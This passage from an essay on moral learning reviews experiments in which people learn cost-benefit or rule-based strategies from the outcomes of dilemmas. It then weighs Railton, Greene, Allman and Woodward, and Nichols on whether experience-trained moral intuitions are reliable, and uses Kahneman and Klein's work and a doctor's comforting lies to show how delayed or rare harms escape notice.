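After the dilemmas, participants in all four experiments answered questions about sacrificial harm, which means harming some people to help more people. In the last three experiments, they also answered questions about deontology, the view that people should follow moral rules whatever the consequences, and divided £200 between charities, knowing that the researchers would carry out one randomly chosen participant's decision. For example, one charity promotes trials that deliberately infect healthy volunteers to speed up vaccine development, while the alternative funds conventional medical research.

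The table gives the differences between the groups, measured in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Experiment | Participants | More acceptance of sacrificial harm in the cost-benefit group | Less support for deontology in the cost-benefit group | More money for the cost-benefit charity from the cost-benefit group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 387 | 0.56 | Not measured | Not measured |
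| 2 | 380 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 834 | 0.52 | 0.20 | No significant difference |
| 4 | 727 | Tested only in people who learned about strategies | Same restriction | Same restriction |

The change therefore carried over to general attitudes, most clearly those about sacrificial harm. The effect on donations was smaller and less consistent. In the second experiment, the cost-benefit group gave an average of £97.70 to the charity that promotes infection trials, while the rule group gave £86.73.

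Participants might have guessed what the researchers wanted and answered accordingly. The fourth experiment therefore put the attitude and donation questions in what looked like an unrelated study by another university, taken about two hours later on average. Among participants who had learned about strategies, the groups again differed in their attitudes and donations.

That restriction makes the fourth experiment less conclusive. The researchers assigned people to groups, then identified these learners from their choices in the dilemmas. People who already favoured cost-benefit reasoning might have been more likely to be counted as learners in the group where it succeeded, and people who already favoured rules might have been more likely to be counted in the other group, so part of the later difference between the groups could have existed from the start. The first three experiments also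 compared everyone in each group, which avoids this problem, but they measured attitudes in the same session as the dilemmas.

### What lesson people took from the outcomes

Someone who pushes the man off the ladder and sees the others escape might learn that pushing is acceptable, that acting is better than doing nothing, or that breaking moral rules for the greater good tends to work. Maier and colleagues call the last kind of learning metacognitive because it concerns how to make decisions. It could affect her later choices about stolen records or animal testing, whereas a lesson about pushing people could not.

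The researchers compared several mathematical models of the participants' choices. In the one that best fitted most of the cost-benefit group, a person estimates how likely each strategy is to produce a good outcome:

estimated chance of a good outcome = (α + good outcomes seen) / (2α + all outcomes seen)

The number α represents prior experience. If α is 2, she begins as though she had already seen each strategy succeed twice and fail twice. After four successes with cost-benefit reasoning and no trials of rule-following, her estimates are 6/8, or 0.75, for the first and 0.5 for the second. The model then turns these estimates into a probability of choosing cost-benefit reasoning:

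P(cost-benefit) = e^(τ × cost-benefit estimate) / [e^(τ × cost-benefit estimate) + e^(τ × rule estimate)]

Here *e* is a constant of about 2.718, and τ measures how strongly her estimates influence her choices. If τ is 4, she has about a 73% chance of using cost-benefit reasoning in the next dilemma.

In the second, third and fourth experiments, models of metacognitive learning best fitted 86% to 93% of the cost-benefit group, but only 28% to 42% of the rule group. Models in which people learned whether to act or do nothing best fitted most of the rule group. Maier and colleagues suggest that the rule group had a harder task because cost-benefit reasoning is a single strategy, while the relevant rule changed from one dilemma to the next. A person who learned to tell the truth could not use that lesson in a dilemma about a sinking ferry.

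The mix of dilemmas may also have encouraged the simpler lesson. In eight of the 13, following the rule meant doing nothing, so a participant in the rule group who learned only to hold back would have seen more good outcomes than bad ones. This is another instance of the credit assignment problem, since many people seem to have learned something other than the pattern the researchers built in, even though that pattern had no exceptions.

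The second experiment also tested for changes in feeling by asking participants to imagine pulling the trigger of a prop gun in a play, much as in Cushman's work. If model-free learning had given rule-breaking a negative value, the rule group should have felt worse about it, but the groups did not differ significantly (*d* = 0.06). Each group did expect better results in new dilemmas from the strategy that had worked before. This suggests that participants had mostly learned what would happen, although the researchers caution that people could have disliked an option first and then made their predictions fit.

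### Separating the two kinds of learning

Thirteen different dilemmas may be too few to reveal model-free learning, which took hundreds of repetitions in the rat. In *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning*, Tahmasebi, Maier and colleagues (2025) had 130 people each face the same dilemma 125 times.

A runaway wagon full of explosives and dangerous pathogens approached a railway junction that participants controlled. If they sent it left, it could contaminate a reservoir and infect about 100 people with a disease that kills 2% of those infected, or roughly two people. If they sent it right, down a track the authorities had closed, it could kill a colleague working there. Going left obeyed the closure sign and the rule against killing, while going right put fewer lives at risk. On either track, the wagon might do no harm.

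The junction also malfunctioned in 30% of rounds, sending the wagon down the track the participant had not chosen. These errors can lead the two kinds of learners to different choices. Suppose someone chooses the reservoir, but an error sends the wagon down the closed track toward the colleague, and he escapes. A model-free learner becomes more likely to choose the reservoir again, because that choice came before a good outcome. A model-based learner becomes less likely to choose it, because she has seen that the closed track may be safe.

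Participants showed signs of both kinds of learning. When the junction worked properly, they repeated their choice 90.2% of the time after a good outcome and 87.0% after a bad one. After an error, the rates were almost identical, at 88.6% and 88.7%, as expected if the two kinds of learning had opposite effects that roughly cancelled out. In a statistical model that combined the two, model-based learning had an average weight of 45%, but the weight varied widely between people.

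*Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others* (Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues, 2020) found that people rely more on model-free learning when the harm would fall on someone else than when it would fall on themselves. But the participants chose between options such as symbols, which bear little resemblance to a moral dilemma.

The effects in the railway study were small, since people repeated their previous choice almost nine times in ten whatever the outcome. Tahmasebi and colleagues also acknowledge that participants may have learned about particular tracks or keyboard keys rather than moral strategies. Neither option had a lasting advantage, because the chance of a good outcome on each track began at 50% and then drifted at random. People still adjusted their choices in response to these outcomes, including some caused by a faulty junction.

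### Learning rules that have no moral point

*Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’* (2025) describes two experiments in which people learned rules that had no apparent moral basis, although the outcomes concerned people's lives. Participants had to choose which of two groups of hostages to save. A picture of a die represented each group, with silhouettes of people inside the spots. Both groups always contained the same number of people, but one die had more spots and fewer people in each spot.

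For 30 rounds, one group of participants saw the word "correct" when they chose the die with fewer spots, and another group saw it when they chose the die with more. A third group received no feedback. Both trained groups learned their rule well. Those trained to choose fewer spots did so in 94% of rounds on average, and both groups mostly kept to their rule in 20 more rounds without feedback.

In the second experiment, with 240 new participants, the hostage groups were unequal in those final rounds. Participants usually chose to save the larger group, even when this meant abandoning the rule. *Moral decision-making 'on the fly'* treats this as evidence that people give up a newly learned rule when it conflicts with saving more lives.

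But half an hour or less of being told which dice were "correct" still affected their choices. People whose rule pointed to the smaller group of hostages saved the larger one only 66% or 67% of the time, depending on the rule, compared with 89% or 85% for people who had received no feedback. Among people with these rules, those who had learned them better saved the larger group less often (correlations of −0.63 and −0.71).

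That training lasted only 30 rounds, and nothing in it concerned what happened to the hostages. Participants could learn from the word "correct" only what the experimenters approved of. Some may have seen the task as a puzzle about dice and learned to give the approved answer without forming any moral belief. The researchers did not register their predictions in advance. They also note that where social norms are visible, people may learn more from watching others than from feedback on their own choices.

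### Learning whose interests count

People might also learn how much weight to give other people's interests. In *A computational theory of learning moral weights*, Spiteri, Maier and Lieder (2026) propose that a person keeps a separate weight for each party a decision affects. The weight for strangers, for example, rises when taking their welfare into account leads to better results than expected and falls when the results are worse.

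Spiteri and colleagues tested this with simulated agents. Some lived in markets, which rewarded cooperation with strangers, and others lived where exploiting strangers was more rewarding. The simulations reproduced two real patterns that link markets to generosity. The first is in how much people in different small-scale societies give away in the dictator game, where one player decides how to split money with another. The second is in how often people return lost letters across 188 Italian municipalities.

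The theory is at an early stage. The laboratory behind the paper lists it as submitted to the 2026 meeting of the Cognitive Science Society. The simulations show that this kind of learning could produce the two patterns, but other processes could too. The study did not observe any person's weights changing.

If the theory is right, it gives little support to the idea that experience teaches moral truth. A merchant who depends on repeat customers would learn to care about strangers, while a raider who never meets his victims twice would learn to disregard them. Both would be responding to what benefited them, which is practical feedback. A moral realist would say that strangers' interests matter equally in both cases.

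What people notice may also affect what they learn. In the summary of a talk, *Learning How to Make Moral Decisions* (UCI School of Social Sciences, 2026), Lieder reports that selective attention controls this kind of learning, and that people learn to take distant others into account by attending to how their own past acts affected those people. If the doctor attended only to the patients in her consulting room, she would learn nothing from the woman who died without seeing her brother.

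### Opposite lessons from the same dilemmas

Based on their experiments, Maier and colleagues argue that learning from consequences can ground people's sense of right and wrong in facts about what causes and relieves suffering, and that such learning can be fast. They add that they don't know whether rules or cost-benefit reasoning would produce better results in real life.

Their participants did learn quickly, but in opposite directions, depending on which strategy the researchers had made successful. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, could reply that this isn't troubling, because the two groups faced different fictional worlds and each learned what worked in its own, just as people in two countries learn to drive on different sides of the road.

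This reply works for the dilemmas themselves but not for the donations. When the two groups divided money between real charities, they faced the same facts, and what had happened on an imaginary ferry was not evidence about the merits of infecting volunteers to develop vaccines. Yet in the second experiment, the groups gave different amounts on average. If there was a best way to divide the £200, at least one group's average differed from it. The study had no group that skipped the dilemmas, so we can't tell which group's donations the training changed, or whether it changed both.

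Someone who thinks it wrong to push the man whatever the outcome would object to more than the donations. On her view, outcomes were a perfect guide to right and wrong in the rule group, where pushing always led to disaster, and always misleading in the cost-benefit group, where pushing always led to a rescue. Participants could not know which group they were in. If people in the two groups broke rules equally often, then across both groups about half of all wrong acts and half of all right ones had bad outcomes. By the earlier test, she could learn nothing from a bad outcome about whether an act was wrong.

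Even a utilitarian should hesitate to treat these outcomes as proof that a decision was right or wrong. If an act is right because of its *expected* results, pushing the man could have been the right decision even though he happened to catch his foot on the ladder. One bad result is only weak evidence that the participant misjudged the chances. In the fourth experiment, 61% of participants said the outcomes were a good reflection of whether they had made the right decision, but a substantial minority did not.

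Maier and colleagues also estimate that at most about 5% of people are strict deontologists, because nearly everyone's choices showed some learning from outcomes. This inference is probably too strong, since a person can believe in duties that don't depend on results and still give results some weight, as most duty-based theories do. For example, someone who thinks breaking a promise is permissible only when it will very likely do a great deal of good could learn from a run of failures that such plans succeed less often than she thought. She would then have reason to keep her promises without changing any of her moral principles.

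The same explanation might apply to the shift in general attitudes. Maier and colleagues argue that the questionnaires measure people's decision strategies more than the ethical theory they accept. If so, someone who became more willing to accept sacrificial harm may only have become more confident that such harm achieves its purpose.

The experiments also gave participants almost everything they needed before the last of the five steps the doctor had to complete in order to learn. Every choice had an outcome, which participants read at once, in green if good and red if bad. In the ferry story, they even read what "your decision" had achieved, which left little doubt about the cause. Causes were harder to trace in the railway study, but participants were still told of each error and saw the outcome within the same round. Outside experiments, many outcomes arrive late or never reach the person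 who acted.

The colours and descriptions matched people's own judgments of the outcomes. In a pilot study with 27 people, the average rating of every good outcome was positive and that of every bad outcome was negative. The researchers then revised the outcomes that people had rated as nearly neutral. This made the feedback clear, but it also removed the cases in which people might disagree about whether things had turned out well. A participant could learn from the outcomes which choice saves the ferry passengers, but she already believed it was better for them to live.

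## Whether moral intuitions trained by experience can be trusted

The participants in these experiments learned from brief training, but most people bring decades of experience to a moral decision. Much of that experience influences them through moral intuitions, which are moral judgments that come to mind without conscious reasoning. After twenty years of comforting dying patients with falsehoods, the doctor may simply feel that the truth would be cruel. Philosophers disagree about whether she should trust this feeling as the product of skill or distrust it as a habit.

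### Intuition as a trained skill

In *What Are Moral Intuitions and Why Should We Care About Them?*, Allman and Woodward (2008) compare moral intuition to the expertise of a nurse described by the psychologist Gary Klein. A novice on a neonatal ward was looking after a premature baby who seemed stable, though rather lethargic and cooler than before. A more experienced nurse thought the baby "just looked funny". The baby's skin was mottled and her belly was rounded. The nurse told the doctor that the baby was in serious trouble. The baby turned out to have early sepsis, which would probably have killed her without immediate treatment.

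The experienced nurse had learned from many earlier babies. Each time, she judged from a baby's appearance whether it was ill, then found out from tests whether she had been right. She might not have been able to state what she had learned as a rule. The novice noticed several warning signs but did not connect them.

Allman and Woodward think moral intuition draws on similar learning about other people, including what they feel and how they are likely to react. They also argue that emotion can improve such judgments. In the Iowa gambling task, players draw cards from several decks, some of which offer large prizes but lose money overall. Healthy players show a stress response in their skin before they consciously decide to avoid the bad decks. People with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region involved in emotion, lack this response and keep drawing from the bad decks, sometimes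 even after they realise they are losing. Psychologists disagree about how much the healthy players consciously know at that stage.

Allman and Woodward try to explain what a moral intuition might detect by looking for information that any plausible moral theory would need. They discuss a case by the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a captain offers to spare nineteen of twenty villagers if a traveller named Jim kills the other one. Williams stipulates that the captain will keep his word. In real life, Jim would have to ask whether a man willing to murder twenty people keeps his promises, and whether the captain wants to draw him into further crimes. Jim's unease could reflect what he has learned about such people, even if he couldn't explain why he felt it.

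Allman and Woodward also describe a woman who suffered frontal brain damage early in her development. She watched a film in which a concentration camp survivor recalled how he and two other boys had promised to stick together. When one of them began to limp, German soldiers shot him, and his friends were too frightened to protest. Healthy viewers rank guilt and shame among the survivor's three strongest emotions, but she listed pain, anger and sadness. She rated the survivor's conduct 2 on a scale from −5 (least acceptable) to 5 (most acceptable), explaining that the choice was between three deaths and one. Allman and Woodward allow that her verdict may be right, but object that she reached it without considering loyalty or the promise. A single patient is weak evidence, but the case shows how someone could count deaths correctly and still miss much of what other people find morally relevant.

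The comparison with the nurse, however, supports intuitions about people's feelings and reactions better than it supports the moral verdicts that people base on them. The nurse could check her judgment against independent tests of whether each baby was ill. The doctor can similarly find out whether a patient felt frightened, relieved or humiliated, and experience may make her very good at predicting this. But she has no such test of whether she wronged the patient.

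### Railton's lawyer and the two siblings

Railton (2014), in *The affective dog and its rational tale*, argues that emotion is a flexible learning system that keeps updating a person's sense of how good or bad the available options are in various respects. He rejects the view that moral intuitions are automatic, push-button reactions. In *Moral Learning*, Railton connects this idea with Hume, who thought that people expect past patterns to continue and revise these expectations when experience contradicts them. Sympathy lets people simulate what it is like to be in someone else's position, so they come to approve of things that benefit others as well as themselves.

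When a rat rests after exploring a maze, its brain replays routes through it, including some it never took, and begins to construct short cuts. Railton takes this as evidence that animals build models of their surroundings and explore them mentally. He thinks people build similar models of each other, and cites evidence that even infants represent the value of agents and actions independently of their own point of view. If he is right, a child could learn that a practice hurts people even if every adult around her approves of it.

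Railton illustrates trained intuition with a fictional story, which Greene retells, about a defence lawyer in a murder trial. She has presented very strong evidence but senses that she is failing to reach the jurors, who find her detached and meticulous style cold. Her unease grows until she abandons that style, speaks from the heart and wins. The feeling comes from years of dealing with people. She can't fully explain it, but she thinks about it before acting, and it leads her to break a habit, which a simple reflex would not do.

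Railton also reinterprets a story by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt. Mark and Julie, an adult brother and sister, decide to have sex once, using several forms of birth control. They hope to enjoy it and become closer, and they do. Most people condemn them anyway and stand by this judgment even when they cannot justify it, which Haidt calls moral dumbfounding. Railton replies that the siblings recklessly risked their relationship, as if playing Russian roulette. People who cannot say what was wrong might still be responding to a real danger, as the nurse was.

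This shows that the condemnation could be sensible, but not that a sense of danger produces it. Someone could condemn the siblings out of disgust and just happen to agree with a sound assessment of the risk. Allman and Woodward, who also defend trained intuition, interpret the same case less favourably. They think people carry over a reaction formed in response to real incest and fail to correct for how the story differs.

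### Representative cases and a good trainer

Greene accepts that intuitions can come from sophisticated learning, but argues that even the best learning process needs a representative set of cases and a good trainer. Someone who learned to fish in the Caribbean may do well in the Mediterranean, but will be poorly prepared for ice fishing in Manitoba. A good trainer is a source of feedback whose rewards match the values at stake. A fishing instructor, for example, has to know which fish are worth catching, and this depends on whether the aim is to eat them, sell them or preserve the stock. The trainer could also be other people's reactions, or one's own pleasure and pain.

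Greene thinks everyday cooperation within a group usually meets both conditions. Children learn not to hit, steal, lie or break promises by dealing with the kinds of people they will live among as adults, and those people's reactions tend to reflect the interests that the rules protect. He thinks the lawyer's skill at reading a jury comes from similarly good training. He also accepts Railton's view of the siblings, though he suspects that evolution and culture did most of the training. Children of close relatives are more likely to be unhealthy, and societies may have learned that sex can harm sibling relationships. Birth control removes the health risk but doesn't protect the relationship.

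The doctor's example suggests that Greene trusts moral intuitions trained by everyday life too much. She and her patients belong to the same community and have no dispute about values, yet both the cases she learns from and the feedback she receives are flawed. The cases leave out the woman who died without seeing her brother, and people reward her with gratitude for reassuring them, whether or not she has told them the truth.

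Greene is much more pessimistic about disputes between groups, such as those over abortion, capital punishment or national health insurance. People learn which opinions their own side rewards. A child who defends the death penalty at dinner gets a frosty silence in a family that opposes it and approving nods in a family that supports it. Children in both families may grow up with strong intuitions about the death penalty, but neither family's reaction depended on whether it is wrong.

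Greene makes the same point by changing the ending of the lawyer's story. Her client belongs to a disadvantaged minority, and in the new version she faces a prosecutor who is even better at reading the jury. He subtly plays on the jurors' racial fears, and they convict an innocent man. His intuitions are as well trained as hers for winning people over. Railton's original story makes intuition look morally reliable partly because he put the more perceptive lawyer on the right side.

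Greene also claims that when moral intuitions conflict, at least half of them must be wrong. Assuming that there is a right answer, this is true of any two people who contradict each other, but not of a whole population. If 90 people in 100 condemn a practice and the other ten approve of it, as few as ten may be mistaken. But his argument needs only the weaker claim that people can't tell which side is right from having a strong feeling, since people on both sides have one.

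Intuitions do sometimes become more favorable to people in other groups. Railton suggests that many Americans came to support same-sex marriage through empathy with gay relatives, friends and colleagues who had previously kept their sexuality secret. Greene finds this plausible but thinks the case may be unusual. Families hostile to gay people often have gay children, whereas a white couple with strong racial prejudices will not unexpectedly have a Black child. Prejudice against gay people therefore did less than racial prejudice does to keep people from meeting those who could change their minds.

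The two sides of a dispute may also have very different experience of the subject. Allman and Woodward would take the intuitions of John McCain, who was tortured as a prisoner of war, more seriously about torture than those of Dick Cheney, the American vice president at the time of the Iraq war. This is a reasonable exception to Greene's pessimism, but experience alone can't be enough. A career interrogator may have seen more torture than almost anyone, but if his superiors promoted him for extracting confessions, those rewards would have trained his moral intuitions badly.

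### The footbridge

Greene thinks unusual hypothetical cases fail the first condition. His main example is the version of the trolley problem in which someone pushes a large man off a footbridge to save five people. Like Cushman and Crockett, he thinks most people object because they have learned an aversion to violent acts themselves. The story stipulates that the push will certainly have the best possible result. Accepting this doesn't remove people's aversion, though they can overrule it.

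The aversion to pushing is useful in ordinary life, where pushing people off bridges almost never saves anyone. But people would feel it in the footbridge case whether or not the good result justified the push. Suppose 95% of people would feel it whether pushing were wrong or right. The ratio of the two probabilities is then 1, so by the test for a reliable signal, the feeling should not change the odds that pushing is wrong.

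Philosophers have often concluded the opposite, that any theory that approves of the push must be wrong. They have criticised utilitarianism in the same way by imagining societies in which slavery maximises happiness. Greene answers that slave owners would then have to gain more than enslaved people lose, and asks whether anyone would accept half a lifetime of slavery in return for owning a slave for the other half. He thinks people's horror at the imagined society comes from what they know of real slavery, which could not maximise happiness.

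Allman and Woodward share much of this suspicion. In the "ticking bomb" thought experiment, torturing a terrorist is certain to reveal the location of a bomb, and nobody will ever use torture in other circumstances. But any experience that has shaped our intuitions about torture comes from a world where torture often produces false information and tends to spread. Allman and Woodward also criticise the philosopher Frances Kamm, who tests whether distance matters morally by comparing imaginary rescues that differ only in distance. They argue that people's reactions to real cases can still influence their judgments, even when they tell themselves that everything else is equal.

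People respond to more than the push itself. Greene reports a variation by Railton where a terrorist with a bomb is about to board a bus. A passenger can save himself and the others by pushing an innocent person into the terrorist, but the explosion will kill both the terrorist and the person pushed. Most people in Railton's informal surveys approved of pushing. Greene suggests that the setting may weaken the aversion to pushing or make it easier to override, but he agrees that intuitions may respond to features researchers haven't yet identified.

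Someone who rejects utilitarianism can also question what the aversion was a response to. In ordinary life, pushing someone to his death has terrible results and also treats him as a thing to be used. Suppose a person has encountered a hundred violent acts, all of which had both features. She can't learn from them which feature made the acts wrong. In the footbridge case, pushing the man uses him but has better results than not pushing him. Her past cases are a poor guide to this one if only results matter, but a good guide if using a person without his consent is wrong in itself, because the man on the bridge is used just as the earlier victims were. We therefore can't decide whether the cases are representative without first deciding which features matter morally. The footbridge intuition is then weak evidence against utilitarianism, but Greene hasn't shown that it is mistaken.

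Greene considers the objection that utilitarians also rely on an intuition, that it is better to save more lives. He replies that this judgment attaches value to a goal, whereas the aversion to pushing someone attaches value to a kind of act, so the rewards and punishments that shaped the aversion did not shape the judgment. This protects the judgment from one source of error but gives no positive reason to believe it. Allman and Woodward suspect that experience shapes intuitions about general principles less than it shapes intuitions about particular cases. If so, experience may also have done less to correct intuitions about principles.

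### How far Greene and Railton disagree

Greene says he and Railton don't fundamentally disagree about what learned intuitions can and cannot do, much as Kahneman and Klein found they agreed about expert intuition. Railton had already warned that biased or unrepresentative experience produces biased or unrepresentative reactions. Greene once suggested that the reaction to pushing was innate, but now thinks learning plays the dominant role.

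Railton emphasises how people build models of each other, while Greene mostly associates intuition with model-free learning. But Greene accepts that some intuitions may come from unconscious models, and argues that these would also be hard to adjust. For example, if the rules of English grammar changed overnight, the newly correct sentences would still sound wrong the next day.

Railton and Greene disagree mainly about how much these limits should lower people's trust in their moral intuitions. Railton treats the limits as a caution within a mostly favourable account. Greene thinks people greatly overrate their moral intuitions, because he believes moral philosophy should mainly help to resolve disagreements, and disagreements are where intuitions are least reliable. Suppose a person makes 1,000 moral judgments by intuition. She is right in 95% of the 900 routine ones, but in only half of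 the 100 that divide her society. Her overall accuracy is 90.5%, which would support Railton's optimism, but someone who consulted her only about controversies would do no better than by tossing a coin. The example shows how both philosophers could be right about the same person's intuitions, though nobody could calculate such figures for a real person without already having a list of correct answers.

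### Whether a good trainer must already have the right values

Greene's second condition raises a difficulty because he defines a good trainer by the values that "we" hold, whoever "we" are. Suppose a community values racial hierarchy and teaches its children to feel disgust at mixed marriages. Its feedback matches its values, so the children have a good trainer by this definition. Although their intuitions will reliably reflect what the community values, they may be terrible guides to how people should treat one another.

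Greene could require instead that the feedback match the *correct* values. The condition would then rule out the racist upbringing, but nobody could use it to certify an intuition without already knowing which values are correct. This problem is easy to miss in his example of a rat that enjoys food laced with a slow poison, so that its pleasure trains it to eat what will kill it. We can see that pleasure is a bad guide for the rat because we already know that death is bad for it, but someone trying to learn what is morally good doesn't yet have the equivalent moral knowledge.

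Part of Greene's argument still holds. If two groups train their members to give opposite answers to the same moral question, then whatever single standard of correctness applies to both, at least one group's feedback fails to match it. An outsider can know this without knowing which group is wrong. The disagreement gives both groups a reason to be less confident.

People who distrust their trained intuitions still need something else to trust. Greene recommends deliberate, model-based thinking, which is good at finding acts that lead to a goal, but someone still has to supply the goal. A planner who wants racial purity could use an excellent model of society to pursue it. Greene recognises that bad training can also mislead a model-based learner. He openly takes some claims as basic, such as that happiness is good, and does not say that experience has established them.

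### Learning moral rules from examples

In *Rational Rules* (2021), the philosopher Shaun Nichols questions whether feelings and habits can explain the detailed structure of people's moral judgments. In earlier work with Ron Mallon, he replaced the people in the trolley cases with teacups. A child who has been told not to break any cups can save several, either by diverting the danger toward another cup or by throwing that cup into its path. Participants were more likely to say that throwing the cup broke the rule, although few people are horrified by a broken teacup. But they mostly thought both acts were acceptable overall, so emotion may still help explain why people treat the rule against killing as much more serious.

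Nichols thinks that people infer moral rules from examples, much as they infer the meanings of words. Suppose a child hears adults criticise people for various harms and considers two possible rules. The narrow rule forbids causing harm, while the wide rule also forbids letting harm happen. If the examples are a random sample of what a rule forbids, their probability is:

P(examples | rule) = (1 / number of kinds of case the rule forbids)^(number of examples)

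Suppose a narrow rule forbids ten kinds of case in which someone causes harm, and a wide rule forbids those ten plus ten in which someone lets harm happen. Each example of someone causing harm is then twice as likely under the narrow rule, so if a child hears five such examples and no others, the evidence favours the narrow rule by 2⁵, or 32 to 1. Under the wide rule, the child should also have heard about someone who merely let harm happen. Psychologists call this reasoning the size principle. In experiments by Nichols and his colleagues, adults who saw only examples of people doing something forbidden tended to infer a narrow rule, while those who also saw examples of people allowing it inferred a wider one.

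On Nichols's account, a person who objects to pushing in the footbridge case may be correctly applying a rule she inferred from good evidence, rather than following a habit that has misfired. But her evidence only shows which rule her community follows. A child in a caste society who heard adults scold people for sharing food across caste lines could just as rationally infer a rule against it. Nichols's account makes the learner look more reasonable than Greene's does, but she still depends on her teachers having a good rule to teach.

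### When an intuition needs a reason behind it

In *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* (*Australasian Journal of Philosophy*), Adam Gjesdal responds to Railton and to Woodward and Allman. He grants that moral intuitions come from sophisticated learning, but denies that this entitles philosophers to use them in arguments without explaining why those particular intuitions are trustworthy. A nurse's excellent judgment about premature babies would not justify relying on her opinion of an elderly man's heart unless someone could show that her training carries over.

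Allman and Woodward concede much of this. They compare a moral intuition to an alarm bell, which gives people a reason to investigate but can also ring when nothing is wrong. Examining the intuition more closely won't settle whether something is wrong, so people should look for independent evidence about what set it off. Their example is the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, which some American commentators dismissed as fraternity pranks. Revulsion at the photographs could have prompted officials to ask how humiliating the treatment was for the prisoners, and whether guards would keep to the cases their superiors had authorised. Officials could answer these factual questions without appealing to the revulsion. Allman and Woodward still think intuition is needed, because people who reason only from a theory tend to consider only a few aspects of a problem.

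A person might also learn to recognise when her own feelings are misleading. Hutton (2025), in *Unreliable emotions and ethical knowledge*, argues that someone with unreliable emotions can still form reliable moral beliefs if she pays attention to warning signs, such as a bad feeling about the emotion itself, a passing mood or other people's reactions. For example, suppose that 60 of a person's 100 emotional reactions fit the situation and 40 do not, and that warning signs accompany 30 of the unfitting reactions and 6 of the fitting ones. If she forms beliefs only when she notices no warning sign, she relies on 54 fitting reactions and 10 unfitting ones, and her accuracy rises from 60% to about 84%.

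The improvement depends on warning signs accompanying unfitting emotions more often than fitting ones. Hutton claims that they frequently accompany unfitting emotions in people who are already moderately virtuous. The doctor may well be moderately virtuous, but she gets no warning sign when she feels that a falsehood would be kind. Her patient looks relieved, her colleagues tell similar falsehoods, and she goes home with a clear conscience.

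## Delayed, scattered and hidden consequences

The doctor's clear conscience is poor evidence that she is acting well. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) concluded that people's confidence in an intuition is an unreliable guide to whether it is correct, even when they have long professional experience. Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors in intuitive judgment, while Klein had studied experts, such as fire commanders, whose intuitions are often superb. Both agreed that the way to assess a person's intuition is to look at the conditions in which the person learned it.

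### When experience produces skill

Kahneman and Klein think skilled intuition requires two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that noticeable signs reliably predict what happens next. A person must also have a good opportunity to learn those connections through long practice and quick, clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a consensus since the 1990s that such expertise emerges only under conditions researchers can specify.

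A fire commander meets both conditions. There are usually some warning signs before a burning building collapses, and he has seen many fires and soon found out whether his guesses were right. Someone who picks shares does not meet the first, because if public information showed that a share was about to rise, buyers would already have pushed up its price. An environment can be regular without being fully predictable. Good poker players lose many hands, but their skill improves their results over time.

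The same person can be an expert at one part of a job and not at another. Kahneman and Klein cite a review by the psychologist James Shanteau, who found expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and chess masters, but poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges and people who select staff. Doctors and nurses appeared on both lists. Kahneman and Klein add that psychotherapists and financial analysts may get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgments, while the feedback on their long-term failures is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". The doctor could similarly be excellent at judging what will calm a patient in the next five minutes, because she soon sees whether it worked, but that feedback gives her no practice in judging how he will spend his last three months.

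### Kind and wicked environments

*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) calls an environment kind if feedback is accurate and plentiful and connects outcomes with the acts or judgments that led to them. In a wicked environment, feedback is poor, misleading or missing.

The main example is a doctor in a New York hospital in the early twentieth century, who was famous for detecting typhoid in its early stages. He felt each patient's tongue before making his prediction, and he always turned out to be right. He was also spreading typhoid from one patient to the next on his unwashed hands. Every patient he infected seemed to give him more reason to trust his own skill.

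Hogarth and colleagues compare the setting in which a person learns with the setting in which she uses what she has learned. They call the environment kind if the two settings match, apart from random error, and wicked if the settings differ systematically. In their example, a manager hires only applicants with high test scores, so he never sees how the rejected applicants would have worked. If he also gives the people he hires excellent mentors, they will do well partly because of the mentoring, and he may give the test too much credit.

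Moral beliefs can produce misleading evidence in the same way. Suppose a shopkeeper believes that people from a nearby village steal, so he follows them around his shop. The honest villagers are insulted and stop coming. A larger share of the villagers who still come are thieves, which seems to confirm his suspicion. Another ten years of experience would not correct his mistake, because seeing more cases reduces random error, and his error is systematic.

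Some moral lessons are easier to learn from experience. A child who snatches a toy sees another child cry within seconds, and has many chances to notice the connection. But much of what adults do to each other, and to people they never meet, has consequences that are harder to learn from. This holds even if we assume that an act is wrong whenever it does more harm than good, so that harm is the right thing to look for.

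### Delay

Learning theorists often represent delay with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that reduces an outcome's weight for each step of time before it arrives. As an illustration, suppose that a comforting lie brings the doctor an outcome worth +1 now and one worth −10 after *n* steps, and that each step multiplies an outcome's weight by 0.9. The lie's value to her is then:

value of the lie = 1 − 10 × 0.9ⁿ

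| Steps before the harm | Value of the lie |
|---|---|
| 5 | −4.90 |
| 10 | −2.49 |
| 20 | −0.22 |
| 22 | +0.02 |
| 30 | +0.58 |

If the harm comes 22 or more steps later, the lie looks good, although the harm is ten times as large as the benefit. Even a harm ten times worse, at −100, would count for less than the benefit if it came 44 or more steps later.

The discount describes how strongly an outcome affects the learner and doesn't imply that later harms matter less morally. It might represent impatience, or the difficulty of connecting a harm with something that happened long before.

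Animals can overcome some delays by learning in stages. Greene describes a rat in a maze that finds cheese after turning right out of a red room. Being in the red room then starts to feel rewarding, so if the rat later reaches it by turning left out of a blue room, it learns to turn left there too. By linking such steps, the rat can learn a route through the maze without understanding where it leads.

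The doctor might likewise learn to treat an unwritten will as a bad sign in itself, long before anyone suffers from it. To do so, she would have to notice that the will is unwritten and know what that tends to lead to. But in the weeks after a lie she notices a calm and friendly patient, so learning in stages may only make the lie more attractive.

### Rarity

A harm can also be too rare for one person to see. If the doctor would see a certain harm after 2% of her lies, and the cases are independent, the chance that she sees none in 50 cases is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. She would need 149 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If she learned of only a tenth of these harms, the chance of seeing none in 50 cases would rise to about 90%.

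A practice that rarely causes harm can still be bad. Suppose 98% of doctors' lies have an outcome worth +1 and the other 2% have one worth −100. The average is 0.98 − 2, or −1.02, so the practice does more harm than good. Yet of every 100 doctors who told 50 such lies, about 36 would see only good outcomes. Kahneman and Klein warn that people who succeed by luck are prone to an illusion of skill.

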